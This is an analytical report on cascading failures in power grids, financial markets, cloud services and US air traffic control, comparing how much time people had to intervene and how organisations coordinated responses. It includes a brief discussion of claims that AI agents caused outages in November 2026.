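The traders were soon passing contracts rapidly back and forth. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep what they bought. A person selling by hand might have slowed as the price fell, but the program took no account of the price.

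In the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, the E-mini fell another 1.7%. Then the Chicago futures exchange's computers stopped trading in it for five seconds.

The pause was meant to keep stop-loss orders from triggering one another. Many investors leave these orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. If few buyers are waiting, one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The exchange's computers checked whether pending stop-loss orders would drive the price beyond an allowed range and, if so, paused trading first. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could take place.

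When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The five-second pause was too short for a person to find out why the market was falling, but long enough for new buy orders to arrive, many of them from other programs.

The exchange's owner, CME Group, argued that the pause helped the recovery. Futures and shares had been falling almost in step, but after the pause futures stopped falling while shares, which had no such control, kept going down. This supports CME's argument, although the company had an interest in showing that its safeguard worked. Only an extreme fall could trigger the pause, so it was bound to come near a low, and prices often rebound from extremes without help. A single event is not enough to tell whether the pause helped or prices would have recovered anyway.

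Many trading firms' own systems also paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check for errors and decide whether to continue. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but according to the joint report, it contributed to a severe shortage of buyers for individual stocks. Some shares in large companies sold for a cent. By about 3:00, most prices had returned to reasonable levels. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

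The exchange's pause and the firms' pauses had different effects because the exchange stopped both buying and selling. When one firm withdraws, its orders disappear but everyone else can keep selling. After this crash, exchanges introduced the five-minute pauses they now use to stop all trading in a single stock.

The fund had about nine minutes between the start of its sale and the steep fall, and more than 13 minutes before the exchange paused trading. It left the program running, and the program kept selling until about 2:51, after prices had begun to recover. The fund's staff could have stopped their own order, but they may not have known how much it was contributing to the fall. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, no person could have worked out what was happening in time to stop it.

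### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, had 89 minutes of warning before its software began placing unwanted orders on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, describes how staff missed the warning and then struggled to understand the failure.

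The fault began with an ordinary software update in the days before. Knight put new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. On the missed server, the switch still turned on Power Peg. A change in 2005 had removed the check that stopped Power Peg once it had traded enough shares, so it would keep placing orders for as long as it ran.

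At 8:01 am, Knight's computers began emailing staff the error "Power Peg disabled". They had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

After the market opened, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders to buy and sell shares. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades and built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

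This time, senior staff noticed almost immediately that a large position was building up when the market opened. It was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Returning to an earlier version often works in software incidents, but this earlier version contained the fault, so those seven servers began sending unwanted orders too.

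Knight could have disconnected the system from the market as soon as staff saw a position they could not explain, without first finding the missing update. If losses built up at a steady rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. But disconnecting would have interrupted service to customers. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do it, and the event ended only when the firm stopped sending the orders.

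An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. The account where the position built up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any system that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted position would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data. The firm fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and the SEC criticised this response as too narrow. Knight had ten months to act on the earlier loss, compared with 89 minutes to act on the emails.

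### How people used the time

| Failure | Time available | Response in that time | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 blackout | About an hour after the first major line failed | 37 minutes to recognise the computer trouble; no large cut in demand | The failing area separated from its neighbours |
| 2025 blackout | 11 minutes after the voltage began to climb | Immediate, but the remedies took too long | The Iberian grid collapsed and separated from France |
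| 2010 flash crash | 9 minutes before the steep fall | The fund left its program running | A five-second automatic pause for futures; buyers' return for shares |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes before the market opened | None before the opening; about 45 minutes after it | Knight stopped sending orders |

Once either grid had started to collapse, or the futures price had entered its last steep fall, nobody could realistically have worked out what was happening and stopped it. People had their best chance to intervene in the slow phase before that. They often missed it, and in Spain, where they did use the time, their remedies were too slow.

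Knight fits this pattern less neatly. Its slow phase ended when the market opened, and its computers then averaged well over a thousand trades a second. But the losses built up over 45 minutes, which was long enough for someone to disconnect the system. A failure made up of very fast actions can still leave people time to stop most of the harm. For AI agents, too, the speed of a single action may be a poor guide to how long people have to intervene.

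A protective step made matters worse in all four cases. A relay disconnected a line that was still needed, generators disconnected when it was most useful for them to absorb reactive power, trading firms withdrew from a market short of buyers, and Knight's engineers restored the faulty code. Most of these steps protected one piece of equipment or one firm at the expense of the larger system. Adding more automatic protection may not prevent cascades unless someone checks how all the devices will behave together.

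### Selection and hindsight

The four cases show that people can miss an opportunity to act in the slow phase, but they don't show how often this happens. Investigators study disasters, not the times when an operator notices a rising voltage and corrects it. The most famous disasters would look much the same whether operators caught nearly all such problems or only half of them.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The 97 emails at Knight are damning because they named the faulty function. Judging whether staff should have noticed them requires knowing how many similar but harmless messages arrived on ordinary mornings. If there were thousands, reading every one would have been a poor use of time, and Knight's mistake was not separating an important error message from the rest.

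Accounts also differ on when the warnings began in Spain. Red Eléctrica maintains that nobody could have even remotely predicted the blackout from conditions at noon. ENTSO-E puts the first significant voltage variations at 10:30. In its own account, Red Eléctrica reports that transformers serving the railway disconnected shortly after 11:00 as the voltage rose, and calls this a possible prelude to what happened later. The company had an interest in showing that its operators could not have known, and ENTSO-E's panel had the advantage of months of analysis.

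Investigators' explanations can also be incomplete. The panel on the Iberian blackout relied on data from many providers, and ENTSO-E does not guarantee that those data are accurate or complete. The joint report on the flash crash did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who placed large E-mini orders that day intending to cancel them. US prosecutors charged him in 2015, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, but how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed.

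A near miss can be even harder to interpret than a disaster. According to testimony to Spain's Congreso de los Diputados, high voltage disconnected several installations on 22 April 2025, six days before the blackout. Some of the same power plants disconnected again in the first seconds of the blackout. In hindsight, the earlier event looks like a warning, but an operator on the morning of the 28th could just as well have taken it as evidence that the grid would recover from such disturbances, because it had recovered on the 22nd.

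## Case reports from cloud services and air traffic control

Cloud companies often publish a timeline within days of a large outage, because customers want to know what went wrong. These timelines separate the stages of a response more clearly than most blackout inquiries, although each company is writing about its own mistakes.

Every duration in the table runs from the start of the outage, and mitigation here means the point when most people could use the service again.

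| Outage | Start (UTC) | Detection | Diagnosis | Mitigation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | About 17:50 | 2 min | 10 min | From 40 min to 2 h 40 min, by region | Over 7 h for the last products |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | 06:48 | Within 23 min | 50 min | 2 h 37 min for the database | 14 h for virtual servers |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | 11:20 | 11 min | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 10 min | 5 h 46 min |
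| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | 16:20 | Within about 40 min | Under 15 h | About 22 h for webmail | 23 h 50 min |
| US air traffic network, 13 November 2026 | About 20:30 | Minutes | Under 4 h 45 min | Under 4 h 45 min | About 4 h 45 min |

Some of these figures are upper limits. Amazon's detection time is the time of its first public notice, but its engineers probably knew earlier. Microsoft began installing a fix 15 hours after the start, so it must have diagnosed the fault before then.

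### Google Cloud

In late May 2025, Google's engineers added code to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. They released the code region by region so that a fault would show up in one place first. But the new code was triggered only by a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet, so the gradual release did not test it.

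On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database used by Google's Service Control, and the database copied it around the world within seconds. New code in Service Control could not handle the blank fields, so the service crashed in every region, restarted, and crashed again. Google had released the code gradually, but not the policy change that triggered the crashes.

Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. A switch to turn off the faulty code was ready after about 25 minutes and took effect everywhere after 40. Faster detection could have saved 2 minutes at most.

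Restarting took much longer in Google's large Iowa region because so many copies of Service Control started at once that they overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to slow the restarts down. Google's public status page had failed too, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

### Amazon Web Services

Amazon's outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services in northern Virginia depend on. Computers find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon runs several copies of the program that updates these addresses, so that updates continue if one fails. One copy fell behind and replaced the current addresses with an old set. Another copy then deleted the old set in a routine clean-up, which left the database with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

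Engineers identified the address problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but customers had trouble starting new virtual servers for another 11 hours. A management program has to keep renewing its claim, or lease, on each physical machine before it can put a customer's server there. It needed DynamoDB to renew leases, so they expired throughout the database outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many leases at once that requests timed out before it could finish them, and the retries made the queue longer.

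Amazon had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers tried several remedies before limiting the incoming work and restarting some of the program's computers about four and a half hours into the outage. The leases were back just over an hour later.

Load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and automatically stop using any that fail a test, then made the outage worse. They were testing new servers whose network settings had not arrived yet, so they kept removing healthy servers and putting them back. Engineers turned off part of this automatic response nearly ten hours into the outage.

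Even instant detection would have let engineers start work less than 23 minutes sooner. It might have shortened the whole incident by more, because fewer leases would have expired during a shorter database outage. Still, restarting systems in an order and at a pace they could handle took most of the 14 hours.

### Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out unwanted visitors. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to classify requests as coming from a person or a program, and the model reads its list of input features from a file.

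At 11:05 on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database. The change caused the query that builds a feature file for the company's filtering software to return duplicate entries, and the file doubled in size. The software allowed 200 features, far more than the 60 or so normally in use, but the new file exceeded the limit and the software crashed. Websites that used Cloudflare began to show error pages.

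An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and an engineer was investigating a minute later. The team needed another two hours to become confident that the file was the cause. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first the new file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which looked more like an attack than a bad file. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside Cloudflare's network, happened to go down at about the same time, and this made an attack seem even more likely.

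Diagnosis took about two-thirds of the time before mitigation. After finding the cause, the engineers needed 53 minutes to stop the bad files and restore an old one. They had already reduced the harm at 13:05, before they knew the cause, by routing two important services around the failing software.

Instant detection would have saved 11 minutes. A list of the past hour's changes might have saved more, since the database permission change came only 15 minutes before the failure. But a company of Cloudflare's size makes many changes in an hour, and a permission change is not an obvious cause when websites stop loading.

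### Microsoft 365

On 12 November 2026, most people who tried to use Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, could not reach their mailboxes. Their connections pass through a gateway, a large group of servers that receive internet traffic and send it to the right service. In July, Microsoft had begun installing a Windows fix made specially for these servers. The fix ran for more than three months without trouble, unlike the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted millions of Windows computers in July 2024 (AP, *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers*).

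The fix had a hidden defect that appeared only under heavy load. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, identifies it as lock contention. A lock lets one task at a time use shared data while others wait. On the gateway servers, tasks competing for a lock used up the processor and memory until the servers stopped responding. Servers with more processor cores were affected more because they can run more tasks at once. Microsoft had run its load tests mainly on weaker machines with fewer cores.

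Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that together triggered the defect:

- **Reduced capacity.** Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service. Microsoft first put this down to an unrelated problem the day before, and in its final report to planned maintenance.
- **Teams traffic.** Microsoft's chat and meeting service had moved from another gateway to the one Exchange Online uses. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Says More Than 80% of Gateway Servers Went Unresponsive* (2026) puts the move at 01:07 UTC, about 15 hours before the outage.
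- **Peak load.** North America was in the middle of its working day.

Microsoft considers this combination within normal limits for servers without the defect. Because of the defect, servers began to lock up, and the gateway automatically sent their traffic to those still working.

A hypothetical example shows how this can spread a failure. Suppose 100 servers share 8,000 requests a second, and the defect locks up any server that receives more than 100. Each server normally gets 80. If ten fail, the other 90 get about 89 each and keep working. If 14 are already out of service, the remaining 86 get about 93 each, which is still safe. But if ten of those then fail, the last 76 get about 105 each and all lock up.

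Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, described the same process in a statement reported in Spiker's *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (2026). More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. The barriers meant to keep a failure in one region from spreading to others also failed, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

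**Why it lasted almost 24 hours.** Microsoft dates the impact from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. The cascade took up less than two hours of this. Recovery was slow for several reasons:

- Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery for a failure in which most of the servers stopped responding.
- Its usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier code.
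- Email and connection requests had piled up, and this traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted.
- Exchange Online was too large to move to Microsoft's other gateway. Teams and several other services did move, and recovered sooner.

Engineers started installing the update at 07:20 UTC, exactly 15 hours after the outage began. They took groups of servers out of service, changed the code, and restarted them together, sometimes more than half a region at a time. A large group can share the waiting traffic, whereas a single restarted server in the example above would receive all 8,000 requests. They began with Asia Pacific, then moved to Europe. Webmail was working normally worldwide by 14:17.

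Nearly nine hours of the outage therefore came after Microsoft had a fix. Even if engineers had started installing the finished update at 16:20, they would still have needed hours to do it safely, though starting before the backlog built up might have reduced that time.

Faster detection could have made a large difference only during the first two hours, and only if it had led engineers to reduce the load. They could, for example, have turned away some connections to keep the remaining servers below the point where they locked up. But moving traffic away from a failed server is normally the right response, so the first few failures would have given them little reason to interfere. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, reports that Microsoft began investigating on Thursday morning, which in Eastern time is within 40 minutes of the start. That left engineers more than an hour to act before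 the low point, if they had understood what was spreading.

Sources differ on how long the outage lasted. In *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, Redmond (2026) reports that email was arriving again after nearly 18 hours, while the official duration was 23 hours and 50 minutes. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), Microsoft declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, almost 36 hours after it began, but that period includes time spent monitoring the service and clearing delayed email.

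### The US air traffic network

On the afternoon of Friday 13 November 2026, about four hours after Microsoft's outage officially ended, air traffic controllers across the United States began losing radar feeds and radio contact. The failure affected 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports, and spread to several of the facilities that guide aircraft near airports.

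The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide as a precaution. ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026) lists reports of instability at 3:36 pm Eastern time and the stop order at 3:54. The FAA says the halt began at about 3:30. Flights resumed at 8:15, so the stop lasted between 4 hours 21 minutes and about 4 hours 45 minutes.

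About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all of them landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, so controllers could still track aircraft and talk to pilots. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the ground stop did not cause all of them.

Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports the FAA's first explanation, that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds destabilised old equipment. Investigators found excess traffic at two sites, a radar station in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio station in El Dorado, Arkansas. L3Harris, the defence company that runs the network for the FAA, had been installing a new router in El Dorado. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites.

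*New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) describes a fuller account that L3Harris gave on 30 November. Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fibre made the problem worse. The routers then sent more messages than the network could handle. L3Harris has asked the manufacturer for a software change.

This account may not be final. EconoTimes' *L3Harris Says Router Incompatibility Triggered FAA Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that an unnamed person familiar with the inquiry told *The Washington Post* that investigators had not made a final determination. The FAA and its contractor also have reasons to describe the failure differently. The FAA blamed its ageing network and said that its modernisation work was not responsible. But a new router and a move from copper to fibre are both part of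 replacing old equipment, so the failure may have come from running old and new parts together.

Faster detection would probably have helped little, because controllers notice quickly when a radar picture drops out. It took hours to find the source, cut it off and make sure the network was stable enough for flights to resume. The FAA has not said how long each step took. Even senior officials had poor information early on. At 4:16 pm, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the problem affected all the en-route centres, but it affected only 17.

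An alarm that identified which sites were sending too much traffic could have shortened the search considerably. Before the investigation was complete, the FAA turned off the routers' broadcast function, which sends a message to many devices at once, at the site where the trouble began and on about 60 similar routers.

### The dispute over AI's part

The two November failures came within days of outages at several large American banks, at United Airlines and in an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. Many people online blamed AI agents. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that on 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages.

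*Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) reports that officials had found no sign of a link between the Microsoft and air traffic failures. Microsoft denied that AI agents had caused its outage. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages were cascading failures, a kind engineers have known for decades, and had "nothing to do with writing code". She compared them to a broken traffic light, which sends cars into the surrounding streets until the whole area is gridlocked.

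Her comparison fits Microsoft's account closely. But an ordinary cascade can start from a bug that an AI system wrote, so how a failure spread doesn't establish how it began. Nobody has produced evidence that an AI-written bug started either failure. Mullin's suggestion would hold for Microsoft only if AI wrote or altered the July fix, or caused one of the other conditions. AI involvement seems even less likely in the routers in the air traffic failure.

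The cluster of outages may also have been partly a coincidence. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received nearly 6 million US reports in the week ending 16 November, the most in a year. But the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, fewer than the typical five. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people tend to see patterns whether or not they exist.

Others proposed a less direct role for AI. Advanced models now find security flaws in software so quickly that companies struggle to fix them all before attackers find them too. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team who linked badly implemented patches to the NSA and bank outages. Bank chief executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress the same. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that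 Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

This explanation has better support than Mullin's, since it comes partly from organisations that suffered the outages. Those organisations also benefit from it, because a rushed repair is easier to excuse than ordinary carelessness. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed only an internal software bug. The evidence concerns the banks and the NSA, whereas Microsoft's trouble came from a fix that had been running since July and the air traffic failure came from incompatible routers.

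If hurried patching did cause some of the outages, AI contributed by giving people more changes to test. This differs from a failure that moves too fast for people to stop. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. If a company slows its patching so that testers can keep up, it leaves more flaws open for longer.

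David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, complained more broadly to Walker that organisations are cutting out the cross-checks and stress tests that would reveal how a system fails. Microsoft did test its July fix under load, but on the wrong machines, so its case suggests that tests need to be more realistic rather than that they are being skipped.

Steinhauer expects the rush to be temporary. He hopes that once companies have fixed the underlying weaknesses in their software, the number of new flaws will fall and patching will slow down. If he is right, outages from hurried patches should become rarer even as AI models get better at finding flaws.

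## Delays when several organisations must respond together

The FAA could stop departures nationwide on its own authority when the US air traffic network failed. If nobody has that authority, people in several organisations must work out together what is failing and who should stop it.

Suppose a shop's website starts charging customers twice, and the fault could lie with the shop or with the company that processes its payments. Besides the usual stages of a response, their staff have four extra tasks:

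- **Find out whose failure it is.** Each company sees only its own half of the transaction and may find nothing wrong there.
- **Reach someone with authority.** The shop's engineer phones a help desk, whose staff cannot switch off payments.
- **Share data.** The logs contain customers' details, so contracts or privacy law may restrict what either company can send.
- **Agree who acts first.** Stopping payments costs both companies money, so each would prefer the other to make a change.

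If one company alone would need 20 minutes to respond, and the extra tasks take 10, 15, 20 and 5 minutes, the response takes 70 minutes. A better alarm would save almost none of the extra 50 minutes. But the shop could avoid most of that delay by closing its own checkout as a precaution, which it can do without anyone's permission.

People may also protect themselves from blame. In September 2003, a line failure in Switzerland led to a blackout across all of Italy except Sardinia. Slides from EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, describe the grid operators blaming each other. Staff who expect such a dispute have a reason to be guarded during the failure.

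### The European disturbance of 2006

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a power line over the river Ems so that a new cruise ship could pass. Half an hour later, continental Europe's grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, the association of the region's grid operators, traces much of the trouble to a change in the switch-off schedule.

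E.ON had planned to switch off the line at 1 am on 5 November. Its neighbours, RWE in Germany and TenneT in the Netherlands, had checked the plan, and the companies had reduced the cross-border capacity available to traders during those hours. The shipyard then asked E.ON to switch off the line three hours earlier. E.ON provisionally agreed on 3 November but told its neighbours only at 7 pm the next day. By then, TenneT's auction rules no longer allowed it to reduce the capacity.

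Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single component. RWE calculated that its grid would be secure with the line off. E.ON's staff judged from experience that theirs would be too, without running the calculation. UCTE's later simulations showed that E.ON's grid, including some of its links to neighbouring grids, broke the rule as soon as the line was switched off.

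| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:39 | E.ON finishes switching off the line, and more power flows through a line linking its grid to RWE's |
| 21:41 | RWE tells E.ON that its safety limit for the link is 1,795 amps |
| 22:07 | The current has passed that limit |
| 22:08 | RWE phones E.ON to ask for urgent action |
| 22:10:11 | E.ON changes the connections in a substation at one end of the link |
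| 22:10:13 | The link disconnects |
| 22:10:28 | The grid begins to separate into three parts |

The two companies had set the protective relays at each end of the link differently. E.ON's relay would disconnect it at 3,000 amps, but RWE's would at 2,100. E.ON's rules also allowed up to 2,550 amps for an hour, so a dispatcher who knew only E.ON's figures would have thought there was plenty of time.

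E.ON said that its dispatchers did not know RWE's setting. RWE replied that it had supplied the figure, most recently in 2003. According to UCTE's timeline, RWE also mentioned its settings by phone about 20 minutes before the split. A company can pass on the right figure without the neighbouring company's dispatcher taking it into account.

E.ON's dispatchers expected the change at the substation to reduce the current by about 80 amps. They were in a hurry, so they did not run a calculation or consult RWE. The simulations showed that the change raised the current by 67 amps. RWE's relay disconnected the link.

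UCTE does not count this rushed decision as a cause of the disturbance, because the grid was already insecure and the loss of another line could have started the cascade. A joint check at 22:08 might have caught the mistake, but it would have been far more useful before 21:39.

E.ON could have asked power stations to change their output, but this takes at least 15 minutes, so it would have had to start by about 21:55 to finish before the link failed. German law required dispatchers to try free measures, such as rerouting power, before paying for changes in generation. They could take emergency measures if time was short, but E.ON saw no immediate need until 22:07.

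According to Agence Europe's *E.ON seeks to clear itself by attributing blackout on 4 November* (2006), E.ON accepted responsibility the day after the blackout and later blamed mainly "errors of human assessment". UCTE named the breach of the N-1 rule and poor coordination between the operators as the two main causes.

### The Southwest blackout of 2011

On 8 September 2011, a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating equipment, and a major line carrying power towards San Diego disconnected. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had no electricity. The grid should have survived the loss of that line, and had done so as recently as July.

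FERC and NERC (2012), in their joint inquiry, found that each organisation had only part of the picture:

| Organisation | What its operators knew | What they did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona Public Service, which ran the line | The line had disconnected | They could not reconnect it within minutes, as they believed |
| Imperial Irrigation District, a neighbouring utility | Their transformers were overloading | The Arizona line had failed |
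| California's grid operator | The line had failed and too much power was flowing into San Diego from the north | Imperial's transformers had failed |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | They could cut off some customers | They needed to |
| The western grid's reliability coordinator | The line and the transformers had failed | The San Diego area was close to being cut off |

When the line failed, its power shifted to Imperial's smaller network and to the lines entering San Diego from the north. Two of Imperial's transformers disconnected within 40 seconds. A third followed about four minutes later, and each loss pushed more power onto the northern lines.

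An automatic device on those lines at the San Onofre nuclear plant would separate San Diego from the north if their combined current stayed above 8,000 amps. The current was about 5,900 amps after the first line failed and 7,800 nine or ten minutes later. It then jumped to 8,400. The device acted after 26 seconds, and San Diego and its neighbours in Mexico lost power within another 17 seconds.

Nobody was monitoring the 8,000-amp limit. California's grid operator believed it had 30 minutes to bring the northern lines back within their ordinary limit, and it called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start.

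San Diego's utility estimated that it could have cut about 240 megawatts of demand in two to two and a half minutes. By the inquiry's figures, that would have lowered the current by roughly 620 amps. The current was still about 8,700 amps shortly before the device acted, so this cut alone might have been slightly too small to prevent that. An order several minutes earlier could have left time for a larger cut.

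The reliability coordinator had the authority to give that order and the widest view of the grid. One of its operators noticed the transformers fail but was waiting for Arizona's line to return to service. The coordinator had two operators on duty in each of its two offices, covering a region with 53 transmission operators, and callers were asking them for information while alarms sounded. They issued no orders during the 11 minutes.

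Some of the problems had little to do with boundaries between organisations. Imperial's own software had shown 44 minutes earlier that losing one transformer would overload another, but the operator did not have the display open and the software did not sound an alarm. Imperial could have reduced the load on those transformers without anyone else's help.

The organisations sometimes dealt with each other quickly. Mexico's utility asked California for emergency power within about three minutes of the first failure. Six minutes later, at a federal power agency's request, Southern California Edison directed a water district to switch off 80 megawatts of pumps. People could pass requests between organisations in time, but nobody understood the whole failure well enough to make the most important one.

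### Software providers and their customers

Companies that rent computing or security services depend on the vendor to fix failures in them. *Embracing the Multi-Party Dilemma* (Butt and Elman, 2023) examines incidents involving vendors at three companies. Sarah Butt and Alex Elman led reliability work at the security company SentinelOne and the job site Indeed.

The VOID podcast episode *Uptime Labs and the Multi-Party Dilemma (Part I)* describes the dilemma as the problem of coordinating a response across teams or organisations with different missions, contexts or incentives. By this definition, it can arise between two departments of one company and might be minor between two companies with the same information and aims.

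Butt and Elman acted as commander and deputy in a simulated incident. In The VOID's *Uptime Labs and the Multi-Party Dilemma (Part II)*, they discuss how unspoken assumptions came to light under pressure. They also had to manage saturation, which occurs when responders face more demands than they can handle. The western grid's coordinator had the same problem in 2011. A single drill with experienced responders can show how such problems arise, but it is weak evidence of how much delay they usually cause.

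A cloud customer has even less control over its vendor than one grid operator has over another. It cannot inspect the vendor's servers or order a repair, and it may not know that the vendor is at fault. During Google's outage in June 2025, customers waited about an hour for the first public notice.

A customer's fastest response to a vendor outage is often one it can carry out alone, such as switching to a second provider or turning off the affected feature. The customer has to build that option before the outage, but it can then act even if the vendor takes hours to make the repair.

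### What reporting deadlines are for

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report serious incidents to regulators, and the EU's AI Act requires the same of providers of high-risk AI systems.

| Law | Deadline |
|---|---|
| DORA, first notice | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
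| DORA, intermediate report | 72 hours after the first notice |
| DORA, final report | One month after the latest intermediate report |
| AI Act, most serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware |
| AI Act, a death | 10 days |
| AI Act, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The AI Act's reporting deadlines are maximums, and providers must report sooner if they establish that their system probably caused the harm. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, so companies have little experience with these reporting deadlines.

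Even DORA's 24-hour reporting deadline is about 130 times as long as the Southwest blackout took to unfold. The deadlines also run from when a company becomes aware of an incident or classifies it, so a bank that takes a week to notice a fault can still report it on time.

When five banks send similar notices within these deadlines, a regulator can see that they share a faulty supplier and warn a sixth bank. Later reports give it evidence about causes, which companies might otherwise keep to themselves. The deadlines are not meant to stop the failure in progress, and shortening them to a few minutes would make staff write to the regulator just when they need to contain the fault.

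Another part of DORA, on financial firms' contracts with technology suppliers, does more to shorten response time. These contracts must oblige the supplier to help in an incident, either free or at a price set in advance, so staff don't have to negotiate those terms during the emergency.

### How organisations can act together quickly

The fastest joint response to the 2006 split of the European grid was automatic. Western Europe lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports in the split, and its frequency fell to about 49 hertz in eight seconds. Equipment belonging to many different operators then cut off about 16,000 megawatts of demand without any phone calls, which stopped the fall and prevented a wider blackout.

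The operators had agreed beforehand to begin cutting demand at around 49 hertz. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid and each device could measure it locally, so the operators did not need to exchange data. The shares they cut ranged from 3% of demand in the Netherlands to 19% in Portugal, but the total was enough.

Exchange-wide trading halts and airliners' collision-avoidance systems also work across rival companies without negotiation at the time. All of these arrangements depend on people agreeing in advance what counts as danger and how to respond.

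A shared coordinator can handle situations that a fixed rule does not cover, but authority is not enough, as the western coordinator's silence in 2011 showed. The coordinator must also know which limits matter and have enough staff to act while answering calls. In 2006, most European operators learned only the next day that their grid had split into three. UCTE recommended a platform that would let every operator see the state of the whole grid in real time.

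UCTE also recommended joint training, after finding that operators rarely held simulations with their neighbours. The recommendation is sensible, but UCTE based it on a single failure and did not compare operators with and without joint training.

Coordination can sometimes slow a response. After the European grid split in 2006, operators reconnected its three parts within 40 minutes, largely without a common plan and after seven failed attempts. UCTE concluded that coordinating the work could have taken significantly longer and might have let the overloaded north-eastern part break up further. The main German operator involved had devices that checked whether conditions on both sides were similar enough before connecting a line, which made independent attempts less dangerous.

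Independent action worked less well when local distribution companies began reconnecting customers before supply had recovered. The reconnections added demand that the grid could not yet meet and prolonged the restoration. Organisations can safely act alone if each can check how its actions affect the others, but the distribution companies did not know the state of the wider grid.

### Lack of practice and conflicting interests

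One way to tell whether rehearsal would remove a delay is to ask whether the delay would still occur if everyone had practised together and knew how the system worked.

Preparation could have prevented many of the delays in these cases. While restoring power in 2011, Southern California Edison and the operators at San Onofre spent 30 minutes debating the conditions for resetting the device that had cut off San Diego. A written procedure and a joint drill could have settled this beforehand. A drill could also have taught E.ON's dispatchers about RWE's lower relay setting, and California's operators that they might have less than 30 minutes to respond.

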